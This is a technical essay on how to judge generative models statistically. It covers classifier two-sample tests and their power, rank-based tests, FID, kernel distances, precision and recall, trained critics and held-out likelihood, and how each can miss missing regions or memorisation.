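Anyone who compares real and generated samples in this way ends up with a number near 50% and has to decide what it means. The usual tool is the classifier two-sample test, or C2ST. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, worked out its statistical properties and proposed it for evaluating GANs. The test has five steps:

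1. Collect equal numbers of real and generated samples and label each one.
2. Shuffle them and split them at random into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
5. Conclude that p and q differ if this accuracy is too high to be luck.

If p and q are identical, the classifier can do no better than chance, and its accuracy on n test samples is approximately normally distributed with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n). To keep false alarms at 5%, the test rejects equality when the accuracy exceeds 1/2 + 1.645/(2√n). For n = 1,000, the standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points and the threshold is 52.6%.

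The test's false-alarm rate stays at 5% however bad the classifier is, because the classifier isn't trained on the test samples. But the procedure doesn't limit how often the test misses a real difference. If the classifier ignores its input, the test passes 95% of generators, good or bad. Lopez-Paz and Oquab write that a test "accepts" equality, but they add in a footnote that this abuses statistical language and means only that the test failed to reject equality.

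### How often would the test notice a missing 2%?

The power of a test is its probability of detecting a given difference. If the classifier's true accuracy is 1/2 + ε, Lopez-Paz and Oquab give the power at a 5% false-alarm rate as approximately

Φ((ε√n − 0.82) / √(1/4 − ε²)).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and 0.82 is half of 1.645.

Even the ideal classifier is only 51% accurate against the earlier generator that omits a region holding 2% of the target, so ε = 0.01. With 1,000 test samples, the power is 16%, so the generator passes about five times out of six. Raising the power to 80% takes about 15,500 test samples.

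| Test samples | Accuracy needed to reject | Power against a true accuracy of 51% | True accuracy detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58.2% | 7% | 62.3% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 16% | 53.9% |
| 10,000 | 50.8% | 64% | 51.2% |
| 100,000 | 50.3% | over 99% | 50.4% |

A pass is very weak evidence when the test has low power. Suppose we consider a generator equally likely to be perfect or to omit the 2%. With 1,000 test samples, a perfect generator passes 95% of the time and the flawed one passes 84% of the time, so a pass raises the probability that the generator is perfect from 50% to only 53%. With 15,500 test samples, a pass would raise it to 83%.

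Accuracy is also an inefficient statistic for detecting this kind of failure. The ideal classifier labels a sample "real" only if it lies in the missing region. Of 1,000 test samples, about ten lie there, and all of them are real. The classifier is practically guessing on the other 990, and the noise from those guesses swamps the signal from the ten. Suppose we instead look only at the samples labelled "real", and reject equality if there are at least five and all of them are in fact real. If p and q were identical, this test would reject at most one time in 32. With the flawed generator, it rejects 97% of the time, using the same classifier and sample size.

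That calculation is for a classifier that is given the missing region in advance. A trained classifier has to learn the region from the few real training samples that lie in it, so its accuracy will usually be below 51% and the test's power lower than in the table.

### Why a trained classifier misses differences

In *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models*, Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues (2024) fitted a single normal distribution to data drawn from a mixture of normal distributions in the plane. Both densities have formulas, so they could compute the best accuracy any classifier could achieve, which is 65%. A neural network trained on too few samples scored about 50%, as did one with too few hidden units, and either result would have suggested that the fit was perfect.

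Bischoff and colleagues also point out that people who develop a generative model want a low score, and can get one by "not investing sufficient time into obtaining a strong classifier". This incentive is unusual, because in most of machine learning a careless experiment makes the developer's own model look worse.

How strong a classifier can be depends partly on how much data is available. A flexible classifier can find subtler differences but needs more training samples, which leaves fewer for the test set that measures its accuracy. Lopez-Paz and Oquab treat this as a trade-off that the tester has to settle case by case. Generated samples are usually easy to produce, so the shortage is mostly of real ones.

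The real samples should also be held out from the generator's training, because otherwise a generator that only reproduced its training set would pass. Lopez-Paz and Oquab recommend running the test against both the training data and held-out data, and treating a clear gap between the two results as a sign of overfitting.

A classifier can also miss a difference because preprocessing removed it from the data. Lopez-Paz and Oquab first ran the test on the pixels of images from many DCGANs. The classifiers were almost perfectly accurate against all of them, including those with good-looking images, because the generators left faint checkerboard patterns. A test that every model fails cannot rank the models, so Lopez-Paz and Oquab then ran it on features computed from the images by a network trained to classify photographs. The results then separated good DCGANs from poor ones.

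Testing on features rather than images is sensible for choosing between models, but a chance result is then evidence only about the distribution of those features. Any classifier that works on the features can also be run on the images, by computing the features first, so the best possible accuracy on the features is at most the best possible accuracy on the images. If the features omit information that separates the two distributions, no amount of training or data will recover it.

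Finally, the C2ST uses only whether each score is above or below 1/2. A classifier may rank the samples quite well and still put nearly all of them on the same side of 1/2. Its accuracy is then close to 50%, even though its scores contain plenty of information.

### Ranking the scores instead

*Conformal C2ST* (Bansal, Chen and Scott, 2026) addresses the threshold problem by using only the order of the scores. The paper illustrates this with two normal distributions in the plane, identical except that q lies 0.5 standard deviations to the right of p. The best classifier draws a vertical line halfway between the two means and scores each point by its distance from the line. Bansal and colleagues spoiled this classifier by shifting the line sideways and, separately, by rotating it about the midpoint.

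A shift adds the same constant to every score, which lowers accuracy but doesn't change the order of the scores. The AUC (area under the curve) is a standard measure of how well that order separates two distributions. It is the probability that the classifier ranks a random real sample and a random generated one in the correct order, so guessing gives 50%. The table shows what the formulas for normal distributions imply.

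| Line | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 59.9% | 63.8% |
| Shifted by 2 standard deviations | 51.4% | 63.8% |
| Rotated by 60 degrees | 55.0% | 57.0% |
| Rotated by 90 degrees | 50.0% | 50.0% |

To use the order in a test, the researcher scores a generated sample and a batch of real samples that the classifier did not train on, then records where the generated sample ranks among the real ones. If p and q are identical, the generated sample is another draw from the same distribution, so every rank is equally likely. This holds for any classifier, even an overfitted or random one. The researcher repeats this for many generated samples, using a fresh batch of real ones each time, and checks whether the ranks are spread evenly. Reusing one batch throughout requires no more samples than the ordinary C2ST, but the false-alarm rate is then exact only in the limit of large samples.

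In the illustration, the ordinary test lost power quickly as the line shifted, and the ranking test lost none. The ranking test also did better under rotation, up to a point. At 90 degrees, the score measures only height, and p and q have the same distribution of heights. The power was then 0.05, equal to the false-alarm rate, so the test rejected no more often than it would have for two identical distributions, even though p and q were as far apart as before.

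In a more realistic experiment, Bansal and colleagues used a generative model that reconstructs images of distant galaxies distorted by gravitational lensing. They deliberately biased the model, then weakened the trained classifier by mixing random values into its weights. The table shows the share of 50 runs in which each test detected the bias.

| Random share of the weights | C2ST | Ranking, one shared batch | Ranking, fresh batches |
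|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 74% | 86% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 30% | 16% |
| 0.95 | 6% | 16% | 2% |

Ranking is clearly better when the classifier is mediocre. When it is nearly random, all three tests usually pass a badly biased model.

Bansal and colleagues also prove that the ranks degrade only gradually as the classifier's estimate of the density ratio p/q gets worse. The proof assumes that this ratio varies enough among generated samples to order them. The generator with the missing 2% violates this assumption, because the ratio is 0.98 for everything it produces. Even with an ideal classifier, its samples tie with 98% of the real ones. After random tie-breaking, their ranks are spread evenly over the lowest 98% of places, and only the top 2% stays empty. Bansal and colleagues check for evenness with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, and they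 would need about 4,600 generated samples to be sure of detecting a gap that small. Ranking therefore corrects for a badly placed classifier threshold, but it helps much less when a generator only omits part of the target distribution.

### Do image generators ever reach chance?

Rafi, Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images*, trained new classifiers to tell real images from generated ones, using digits, two sets of faces and everyday objects. The classifiers were almost always right on unaltered images. To find out how much of each image they would have to remove before the difference disappeared, the researchers blurred, cropped and shrank the real and generated images in the same way and trained new classifiers from scratch each time.

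Here are some of the accuracies after shrinking. For the FFHQ faces they are those of the best classifier.

| Generator | Real images | 16×16 pixels | 4×4 pixels | One pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | FFHQ faces | 86.2% | 58.4% | 52.6% |
| VD VAE | FFHQ faces | 91.9% | 69.3% | 57.0% |
| Latent diffusion | FFHQ faces | 73.7% | 58.1% | 54.7% |
| DCGAN (SRNet classifier) | CelebA faces | 99.8% | 90.5% | 54.1% |
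| Midjourney | ImageNet photographs | 78.4% | 69.1% | 58.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | ImageNet photographs | 89.7% | 80.2% | 67.8% |

Rafi and colleagues found that classifiers were still 58% to 69% accurate on FFHQ faces shrunk to 4×4 pixels, a size at which a person can no longer recognise a face. Their summary nevertheless gives 4×4 pixels as an example of the extreme degradation needed to make classifiers fail. When the faces were reduced to a single pixel, accuracy for StyleGAN2 was 52.6%. The paper counts anything from 50% to 55% as roughly chance, but the FFHQ test set had 28,000 images, which makes the standard deviation 0.3 percentage points. The single-pixel result is therefore nearly nine standard deviations above chance, so the faces are still statistically distinguishable. Choosing the best of three classifiers inflates the accuracy a little, but not enough to explain this difference.

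The differences also extended beyond fine texture. When Rafi and colleagues replaced each face with the positions of 68 landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes, the best classifiers were still 75% to 78% accurate.

The ImageNet comparison is harder to interpret. Midjourney and Stable Diffusion are general text-to-image models that were not trained specifically to reproduce ImageNet. A classifier may be detecting their tendency toward certain colours or compositions, which is a real difference between the distributions but not necessarily a failure of the models at their own task. The generators in the study also date from 2023 or earlier, so the results do not show how newer ones would perform.

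Still, most of the study's classifiers were small, some with only about 13,000 weights, and they easily told generated digits and faces from real ones. So if someone reports 50% accuracy on raw images from a generator, a mistake in training the classifier is a more likely explanation than a perfect generator.

### Planting a difference to see if the test finds it

One way to notice such a mistake is to test the classifier on known differences, as Rafi and colleagues did. They altered copies of real handwritten digits by blurring them slightly, adding a tiny amount of noise, reducing the grey levels from 256 to 64, or changing a few pixels. The altered digits look almost identical to the originals, but the classifiers told them apart with more than 90% accuracy.

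They also ran the opposite control, training classifiers to separate two random halves of the real digits, and accuracy stayed at about 50%. This control matters because a classifier can exploit irrelevant differences in how files were prepared. For the same reason, Rafi and colleagues rounded all digit images to the same number of grey levels before comparing them, so that no classifier could separate them by detecting extra decimal places.

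Planting a known difference in the data tests the whole procedure, including the architecture, training and sample size. The power formula covers only the sample size, since it takes the classifier's accuracy as given. But a planted difference is informative only about similar differences. Blur and noise change every image, which gives the classifier tens of thousands of examples to learn from, so detecting them is weak evidence that it would detect missing variety. To test whether it would, one can remove every 7 with a crossbar from half of the real data and train the classifier to separate the two halves. Repeating this with regions that hold 5%, 2% and 1% of the data would show roughly how small a missing region the classifier can detect.

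### How scientists read a chance result

In the sciences the target is often a simulator, so researchers can produce as many "real" samples as their computing resources allow. One common use is simulation-based inference, in which a network learns which parameter values are plausible given an observation. To test the network, a researcher draws parameters from their assumed distribution and simulates an observation from them. The parameters and the observation form a real pair. A generated pair keeps the same observation but replaces the parameters with ones the network generates for it. A classifier is then trained to tell the two kinds of pair apart.

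The classifier must receive both the parameters and the observation. If a network ignored the observation and always drew parameters from the assumed distribution, those parameters would look perfect on their own, and the classifier could detect the failure only from their mismatch with the observation.

Dax, Heimel and Louppe (2026), in *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning*, recommend classifier tests as a first check because telling samples apart is easier than generating them, so a classifier often picks up features that the generative network missed. The classifier can also take quantities known to be hard to learn as extra inputs. But they warn that passing almost any existing validation test is necessary for accurate inference, not sufficient. Passing several tests strengthens the evidence but does not formally guarantee accuracy.

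Particle physicists use generative networks as fast substitutes for detector simulations. In *Generative Models and Statistical Validation*, Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka (2026) write that an AUC near 0.5 is consistent with a faithful model, but also with a classifier that "failed to learn the relevant differences". They add that two distributions never match exactly in practice, so any test will reject equality if it has enough samples. They therefore think validation should measure how large the remaining differences are and where they lie, instead of giving a yes or no.

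Diefenbacher and colleagues check the classifier by turning its output C into a weight, C/(1 − C), which estimates p/q. If the classifier is good, weighting the generated samples this way should make their histograms match those of the real data. If the histograms still visibly disagree, they conclude that the classifier is unreliable. The check can catch a classifier that learned nothing, because such a classifier gives every sample a weight of 1 and leaves any visible difference in place.

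The histograms can disagree even when the classifier is perfect if the generator omits a region entirely, since there are then no generated samples there to reweight. Computing the weights of real samples as well, as Diefenbacher and colleagues recommend, distinguishes this case from a poor classifier, because a good classifier gives very large weights to the real samples in the missing region.

In *Normalizing Flow Emulator for Gravitational Wave Detection Probability*, Gassert, Magaña Hernandez and colleagues (2026) trained a generative model on a table of simulated black-hole and neutron-star mergers, with 13 numbers per event. They write that if a classifier does no better than random guessing, "the generative model is reproducing the data well", but this does not follow in general.

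Their evidence is better than this sentence suggests. Before testing the model, they planted small errors in the real data, such as shifting one of the 13 columns by a tenth of its standard deviation, and calculated how many samples each of four kinds of test would need to detect them 95% of the time. PQMass, which divides the space into cells and compares the number of samples in each, needed the most, at about 30,000. They had about 47,000. Neither the classifier nor the other tests found a meaningful difference between the model's samples and the real data.

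Gassert and colleagues' tests would therefore probably have caught errors of the same kind and size as the ones they planted. If a column is normally distributed and independent of the others, and the model shifts it by a tenth of a standard deviation, a classifier can reach at most 52% accuracy. If the model omits 2% of the events, the limit is 51%, and they did not plant an error of that sort. Their result is much weaker evidence about rare kinds of merger that the model might leave out.

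### What a report of a chance result should state

"The classifier was at chance" gives a reader almost nothing to work with. A useful report would include:

- The classifier class: which architectures and sizes, whether they received raw data or features, and whether they judged samples singly or in batches.
- The tuning effort: how many training samples, settings and restarts the researchers tried, and whether accuracy was still rising when they stopped. They should choose the final classifier on separate validation data. Testing 20 independent classifiers and keeping the best would raise a 5% false-alarm rate to 64%.
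- The sample size: how many real and generated samples were in the test set, with a confidence interval for the accuracy.
- The smallest detectable advantage: for an accuracy test with 5% false alarms and 80% power, this is about 2.5/√n, or 0.08 for 1,000 test samples. It refers to the advantage of the trained classifier, which may be well below that of the best classifier in its class.
- The planted differences: what the researchers planted, what the classifier caught and what it missed.

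For example, researchers might report that three architectures with up to ten million weights, trained on 200,000 raw samples with 20 settings each, reached at most 50.1% accuracy on 100,000 held-out samples. The test had 80% power to detect an accuracy of 50.4%. The same procedure detected the removal of a cluster holding 2% of the real data but did not detect the removal of one holding 0.5%. A reader would then know that a generator could have dropped a cluster of the smaller size and still passed.

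## Do other evaluation measures close the gap?

Most papers on image generators report the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, instead of a classifier test. Lower values are better. To compute it, a researcher runs real and generated images through Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, and records 2,048 features of each image. If the real features have mean μ_r and covariance matrix Σ_r, and the generated ones have mean μ_g and covariance matrix Σ_g, then

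FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^(1/2)),

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. With a single feature, this is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations.

The Fréchet formula uses only the means and covariances of the two distributions. Let p be a standard normal distribution, and let the generator output −1 or 1 with equal probability. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, so a Fréchet score on the raw values is zero. But the total variation distance is 1, because a normal draw has probability 0 of being exactly −1 or 1. W1 is about 0.54, the average gap between |x| and 1 when x is drawn from p, because the optimal transport moves every positive number to 1 and every negative number to −1. Even a single neuron, max(x, 0), can distinguish the two distributions, since its average output is 0.50 on the generator's samples and 0.40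 on the normal distribution.

FID is zero exactly when every quadratic function of the features has the same average on real and generated images. It therefore works like a restricted discriminator class, and a generator can reach zero FID by matching about 2.1 million averages, one for each feature and one for each pair of features. By Carathéodory's theorem, some weighted list of about 2.1 million real images has exactly the same averages.

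A generator that only replayed 50,000 of ImageNet's 1.2 million training photographs would get an excellent FID. In *The Fault in Our Metrics*, Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026) scored random subsets of these photographs against the full set. A subset of 10,000 had an FID of 4.13, one of 30,000 had 1.37 and one of 50,000 had 0.85.

Images can score well on FID without being recognisable. Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, started from 512 images of noise and adjusted their pixels until the mean and covariance of their Inception features approached those of a reference set of photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, a better score than the 58.6 of 512 held-out photographs. The photographs scored badly because 512 samples are too few to estimate such a large covariance matrix. Chen had also fitted the noise images to the same reference set used for scoring,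 an advantage that ordinary training does not give a generator.

### Better FID, worse images

Some recent methods optimize FID directly. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) used it as a training loss and reached an FID of 0.72 with a generator that makes each image in one step. The model with the best FID often did not produce the best-looking images. *AdvFD* (2026) learned a single noise pattern that lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56 when added to images, but left visible artefacts.

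FID can also mislead when nobody has optimised for it. Vashist and colleagues compared two one-step generators, Drifting-L and iMF-XL/2. Drifting-L has the better FID, 1.24 against 1.48, but it was much worse, at 213 against 139, when they computed the same Fréchet distance on features from DINOv2, a newer network trained without labels. It was also worse on precision, recall and their own measure. They conclude that FID has saturated, so small differences in it are no longer a reliable sign of progress.

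The FID of a subset of n real photographs is almost exactly proportional to 1/n, so 100,000 real photographs should score about 0.4. A version of the generator JiT-H that was trained to minimise FID gets 0.39 on 100,000 samples, which makes it as good as real data by this measure. But its distance on DINOv2 features is 124, which is worse than the original JiT-H's 80. The new version also makes each image in one step instead of 99, which may explain part of the decline.

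Replacing Inception with DINOv2 therefore reveals differences that FID misses, but the Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features still compares only means and covariances.

### Kernel distances

The kernel distance MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) can go beyond means and covariances. For a kernel k, its formula is

MMD² = average k between two real samples + average k between two generated samples − 2 × average k between a real and a generated sample.

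MMD is also the largest gap in averages over a ball of functions built from the kernel, so the choice of kernel determines what it can detect. The Kernel Inception Distance, or KID, uses a cubic polynomial of the Inception features, so it is zero whenever the two distributions have the same average for every product of up to three features. On raw values, a cubic kernel cannot distinguish the coin from the normal distribution, because the averages of x, x² and x³ are the same for both. They first differ in the average of x⁴, which is 1 for the coin and 3 for the normal distribution.

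In principle, MMD with a Gaussian kernel, exp(−(x − y)²/(2s²)), detects every difference between two distributions. For the coin and the normal distribution, MMD is 0.21 when s is 1 but below 0.0001 when s is 10, because the functions in the ball are then so smooth that they hardly bend between −1 and 1. In any ordinary experiment, sampling noise would hide such a small distance.

Chen measured how much these choices matter. Each comparison used two sets of 200 real CIFAR-10 images, with each image represented by 128 numbers derived from its Inception features. Chen altered one set in one of eight ways, for example by shifting it, shrinking its spread or making it bimodal with the same mean and covariance, and used twelve existing measures as tests with a false-alarm rate of 5%. KID was the best at detecting shifts and FID at detecting changed linear relationships between features, but each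 of the twelve detected at least one kind of alteration no more than 8% of the time. Chen's own measure, ZID, which combines six statistics, detected each of the eight at least 70% of the time. This is good evidence for combining measures, though Chen chose the alterations, and ZID might do less well on others.

In a separate test that removed two of the ten classes, FID had the highest power, 93%, compared with 85% for ZID, 15% for the classifier test and 10% for recall. FID is still worth using even though it misses some differences, because a missing class usually shifts the mean of the features.

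### Precision and recall

A single distance does not show whether a generator makes unrealistic images or too few kinds of realistic ones. Precision and recall measure these two failures separately. Precision uses a ball around the features of each real image, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest real neighbour. It is the share of generated images whose features fall inside at least one of these balls. Recall is the same measure with the real and generated images swapped.

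Measuring precision and recall separately can be informative. Chen tested DiT-XL/2, an image model with a guidance setting that trades variety for quality. With strong guidance, precision could be as high as 0.89 while recall was only 0.025. With the weakest guidance, recall averaged 0.75 and precision was between 0.4 and 0.65.

But the balls can be much too large. Vashist and colleagues give an example with five real points at the corners of a pentagon of radius 1. The generated points are the centre and corners of a slightly larger pentagon, turned by 36 degrees. Every generated point is at least 0.66 from the nearest real one, yet precision and recall are both perfect for k = 1, and the Fréchet distance is zero because the means and covariances match.

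*Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* describes an even more extreme case, in which the generated set consists of only the two training images that lie farthest apart. The ball around each one reaches the other, so it contains every training image. These two images therefore achieve perfect precision and recall when the training set is the reference.

A good generator can also score badly. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) found that precision and recall fail to detect a match between two identical distributions. In Vashist and colleagues' tests, 10,000 real photographs had a precision of only 0.51 and a recall of 0.52 against other real photographs when k was 1. The scores also depend heavily on k. Raising it from 1 to 10 increased recall for iMF-XL/2 from 0.44 to 0.91.

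The table shows what happened when Vashist and colleagues changed a set of 50,000 real photographs in known ways.

| Photographs in the set | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 classes equally common | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| 100 of the classes make up 90% of the set | 26.64 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 500 of the classes missing | 7.80 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Only 20,000 distinct photographs | 1.82 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
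| Only 10,000 distinct photographs | 3.47 | 0.76 | 0.00 |

Recall improved when most classes became rare, because a few images are enough to mark a region as covered. It fell to zero in the last row only because every photograph appeared five times, so each photograph's third-nearest neighbour was a copy of itself and the ball around it had zero radius.

Vashist and colleagues propose averaging the distance from each image to its nearest neighbour in the other set, instead of using balls. This Chamfer distance, measured from real images to generated ones, increased for all four altered sets. But it shares a flaw with the batch version of W1. If the target is a normal distribution in many dimensions, a generator that always outputs the centre would score better than a perfect one, whichever direction the distance is measured in. Vashist and colleagues did not test such a generator, so it is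 unclear whether this happens with image features.

### Matching samples one to one

Naeem and colleagues proposed replacing recall with coverage, the share of balls around real images that contain at least one generated image. If ten real images lie close together and one generated image falls among them, coverage can count all ten as covered.

*CADMA* (2026) instead pairs real and generated images, using each image at most once and pairing only images that are close enough. The score is the largest share of real images that can be paired. In the example of ten images, only one real image can be paired, so that group scores 10%. The difference between coverage and this score measures how much of the target the generator produces too rarely.

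The main experiment used two sets of CIFAR-10 photographs with 2,500 images per class, one of which stood in for the generated images. In that set, the researchers gradually replaced images from nine classes with more images from the tenth. The correct score, which is one minus the total variation distance between the two sets' class proportions, therefore fell linearly from 1 to 0.1. Recall and coverage were off by 0.25 and 0.24 on average, and were mostly too high. *CADMA* was off by 0.04, and the best of the older measures by 0.05.

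This convincingly improves the detection of unbalanced output, but it does not help against memorisation, because the training photographs are themselves a fair sample of the target. If a generator replayed many of them in the right proportions, its output would have about as many partners among held-out photographs as a perfect generator's output.

*Position* (2025) tested the existing measures of realism and variety with simple checks, using pass criteria fixed in advance, and every measure failed many of the checks.

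### A critic trained from scratch

Gulrajani and colleagues detected a replay of the CIFAR-10 training set with a critic whose score they call the CNN divergence. They train the critic from scratch for each generator, on up to 25 million generated images. On held-out images, a GAN scored better than the replay.

The older measures gave the opposite ranking, with the replay scoring better than the GAN. The Inception Score, where higher is better, rises when a classifier is confident about each image and the predicted classes are equally common. It was 6.5 for the GAN and 11.3 for the replay. FID against held-out images, where lower is better, was 38.6 for the GAN and 5.6 for the replay, so using held-out data did not make FID penalise memorisation.

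Gulrajani and colleagues then asked how many training images a replay must contain to beat a well-trained GAN, this time on small ImageNet pictures.

| Measure | Generated images used | Memorised images needed to beat the GAN |
|---|---|---|
| Inception Score | 50,000 | 32 |
| FID | 50,000 | 1,024 |
| CNN divergence, small critic | 25 million | 32,768 |
| CNN divergence, full critic | 25 million | over 1 million |

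The small critic had a quarter as many channels in each layer, and its lower threshold fits the theory of limited discriminators. The GAN's images were also less realistic than photographs, so these numbers depend on the relative weight of variety and quality in each measure.

The CNN divergence may favour GANs, because its critic closely resembles a GAN's discriminator. On CIFAR-10 it scored PixelCNN++, a model trained by maximising likelihood, at 16.2, worse than the replay. Likelihood would have ranked PixelCNN++ far above the replay.

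*Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* shows how a generator can get a good score from such critics by memorising. The generator output one of 1,000 memorised handwritten digits each time, with fresh random noise added. With strong noise, it scored much better than all 60,000 clean training digits, even though one would expect noise to make the images easier to recognise as fake. The critic never received the same image twice, so it could not learn the short list. Drawing a fixed set of 60,000 noisy images before training the critic removed the effect, and more noise then made the score worse.

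The critic in that experiment was a small fully connected network, so a convolutional critic might be less vulnerable to the trick. The researchers also found little difference between fixed and fresh samples from real GANs, which suggests that GAN images contain much less of this noise. Still, using many samples does not by itself make a critic reliable, because trivial differences among them can be mistaken for real variety.

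### Closer to the data but less useful

In *Beyond Realism*, Simionescu and Costa (2026) compared resemblance with usefulness on an artificial classification problem with 40 features. They split the data into four equal parts, used one to stand in for a generator's output, and replaced a growing share of it with copies of training examples. To measure usefulness, they added this part to the training data and measured how much a classifier improved, relative to its improvement from adding as many new real examples.

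As the share of copies grew, the gain steadily fell, while MMD, precision, recall, density and coverage all improved. Copying moved the classifier test closer to chance in one set of runs and further from chance in another. The task was simple, and copies add little to what a classifier has already learned. But a developer who looked only at the standard measures would have chosen the sets with the most copying.

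Simionescu and Costa also tested trained image generators. On CIFAR-10, a small StyleGAN2 ranked third by both FID and KID, but adding its images to the training data gave no benefit. A transformer-based model ranked fourth by both, and its images gave the largest benefit. This benefit depends on the chosen task and classifier, and it does not measure closeness to the target either, because a generator can improve a classifier by producing helpful examples in the wrong proportions.

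### Held-out likelihood

Some models, including most language models, can compute the probability q(x) that they assign to any given sample. Researchers can then average log q(x) over held-out real data:

average log q(x) = −(entropy of p) − KL(p‖q).

The entropy of p is the same for every model, so the model with the higher average log-likelihood has the lower Kullback–Leibler divergence. But nobody knows the entropy of real photographs or text, so we can use the score to rank models but not to measure how far the best one is from the target.

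Likelihood can be very sensitive to missing regions. If a model gives zero probability to a region that holds 2% of the target, a single held-out sample from that region makes the model's average log-likelihood minus infinity. A set of 100 held-out samples has an 87% chance of including at least one from that region. The accuracy test needed about 15,500 test samples to detect the same generator's error with 80% power.

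That advantage mostly disappears if the model gives the region a little probability. Suppose it assigns the region a hundredth of the correct amount and spreads the rest proportionally. KL(p‖q) is then 0.07 nats, which is easy to overlook in the score of an image model. A researcher might find the failure by inspecting the samples with the lowest probabilities under the model, but the average alone would not reveal it.

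Held-out likelihood also detects memorisation. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) considers a lookup table of training images, which produces convincing samples but has a poor likelihood on new images. Adding imperceptible noise to each output still leaves the likelihood poor, because the new images lie far from the stored ones.

Likelihood would also expose a pseudorandom generator if its probabilities were available, because a typical random string has probability zero under Goldreich's generator. But computing those probabilities quickly would break the generator, so no efficient method can do it if the generator is secure. A model with a fast and exact likelihood therefore cannot be limited to a small set of outputs without this test detecting it.

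Likelihood is a poor measure of sample quality. As the earlier example showed, a model that outputs noise 99% of the time can have a log-likelihood only a few nats below that of a good model. Gulrajani and colleagues cite two PixelCNN models with similar likelihoods, close to the best at the time, but one generated much less realistic images. Likelihood is also unavailable for many generators. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) notes that GANs provide no explicit expression for it. For the usual GAN architecture, the true log-likelihood is minus infinity even when training has gone well, because the outputs lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the data space.

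### Which combinations cover which failures?

Using several measures together helps most when they fail for different reasons. FID, KID, precision and recall often use the same Inception features, and when they do, none of them can detect a difference that is missing from those features. Agreement between them is then weaker evidence than agreement between four independent measures.

| Failure | Measures that can reveal it | What they can still miss |
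|---|---|---|
| Unrealistic images | Precision, a critic on raw pixels, human inspection | Flaws that are too rare to appear in the sample |
| Missing or rare classes | FID together with one-to-one matching | Classes that the features do not separate |
| Copying the training set | Held-out likelihood; a critic scored on training and held-out data | Noisy copies, if only a critic is available |
| Few distinct outputs | The birthday test, a critic with millions of samples | Lists much longer than the square of the sample size |
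| A small missing region | Held-out likelihood, a classifier checked on planted gaps | Regions that the model gives slightly too little probability |

For a model with an exact likelihood, a reasonable combination is held-out likelihood to detect missing regions and memorisation, a critic on raw data to assess sample quality, and one-to-one matching to check proportions. For a GAN, the critic and a search for duplicates have to replace likelihood, and they are much worse at detecting a generator that only draws from a long fixed list of samples.

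None of these measures works for a pseudorandom generator that offers only samples, or for a list so long that the test never draws a repeat and the critic cannot learn it. The real data are also limited, since a region that holds 0.01% of the target has a 37% chance of being absent from a test set of 10,000 images. When it is absent, every measure that relies on those images will give almost the same score whether the generator covers the region in the right proportion or omits it and produces slightly more of everything else.
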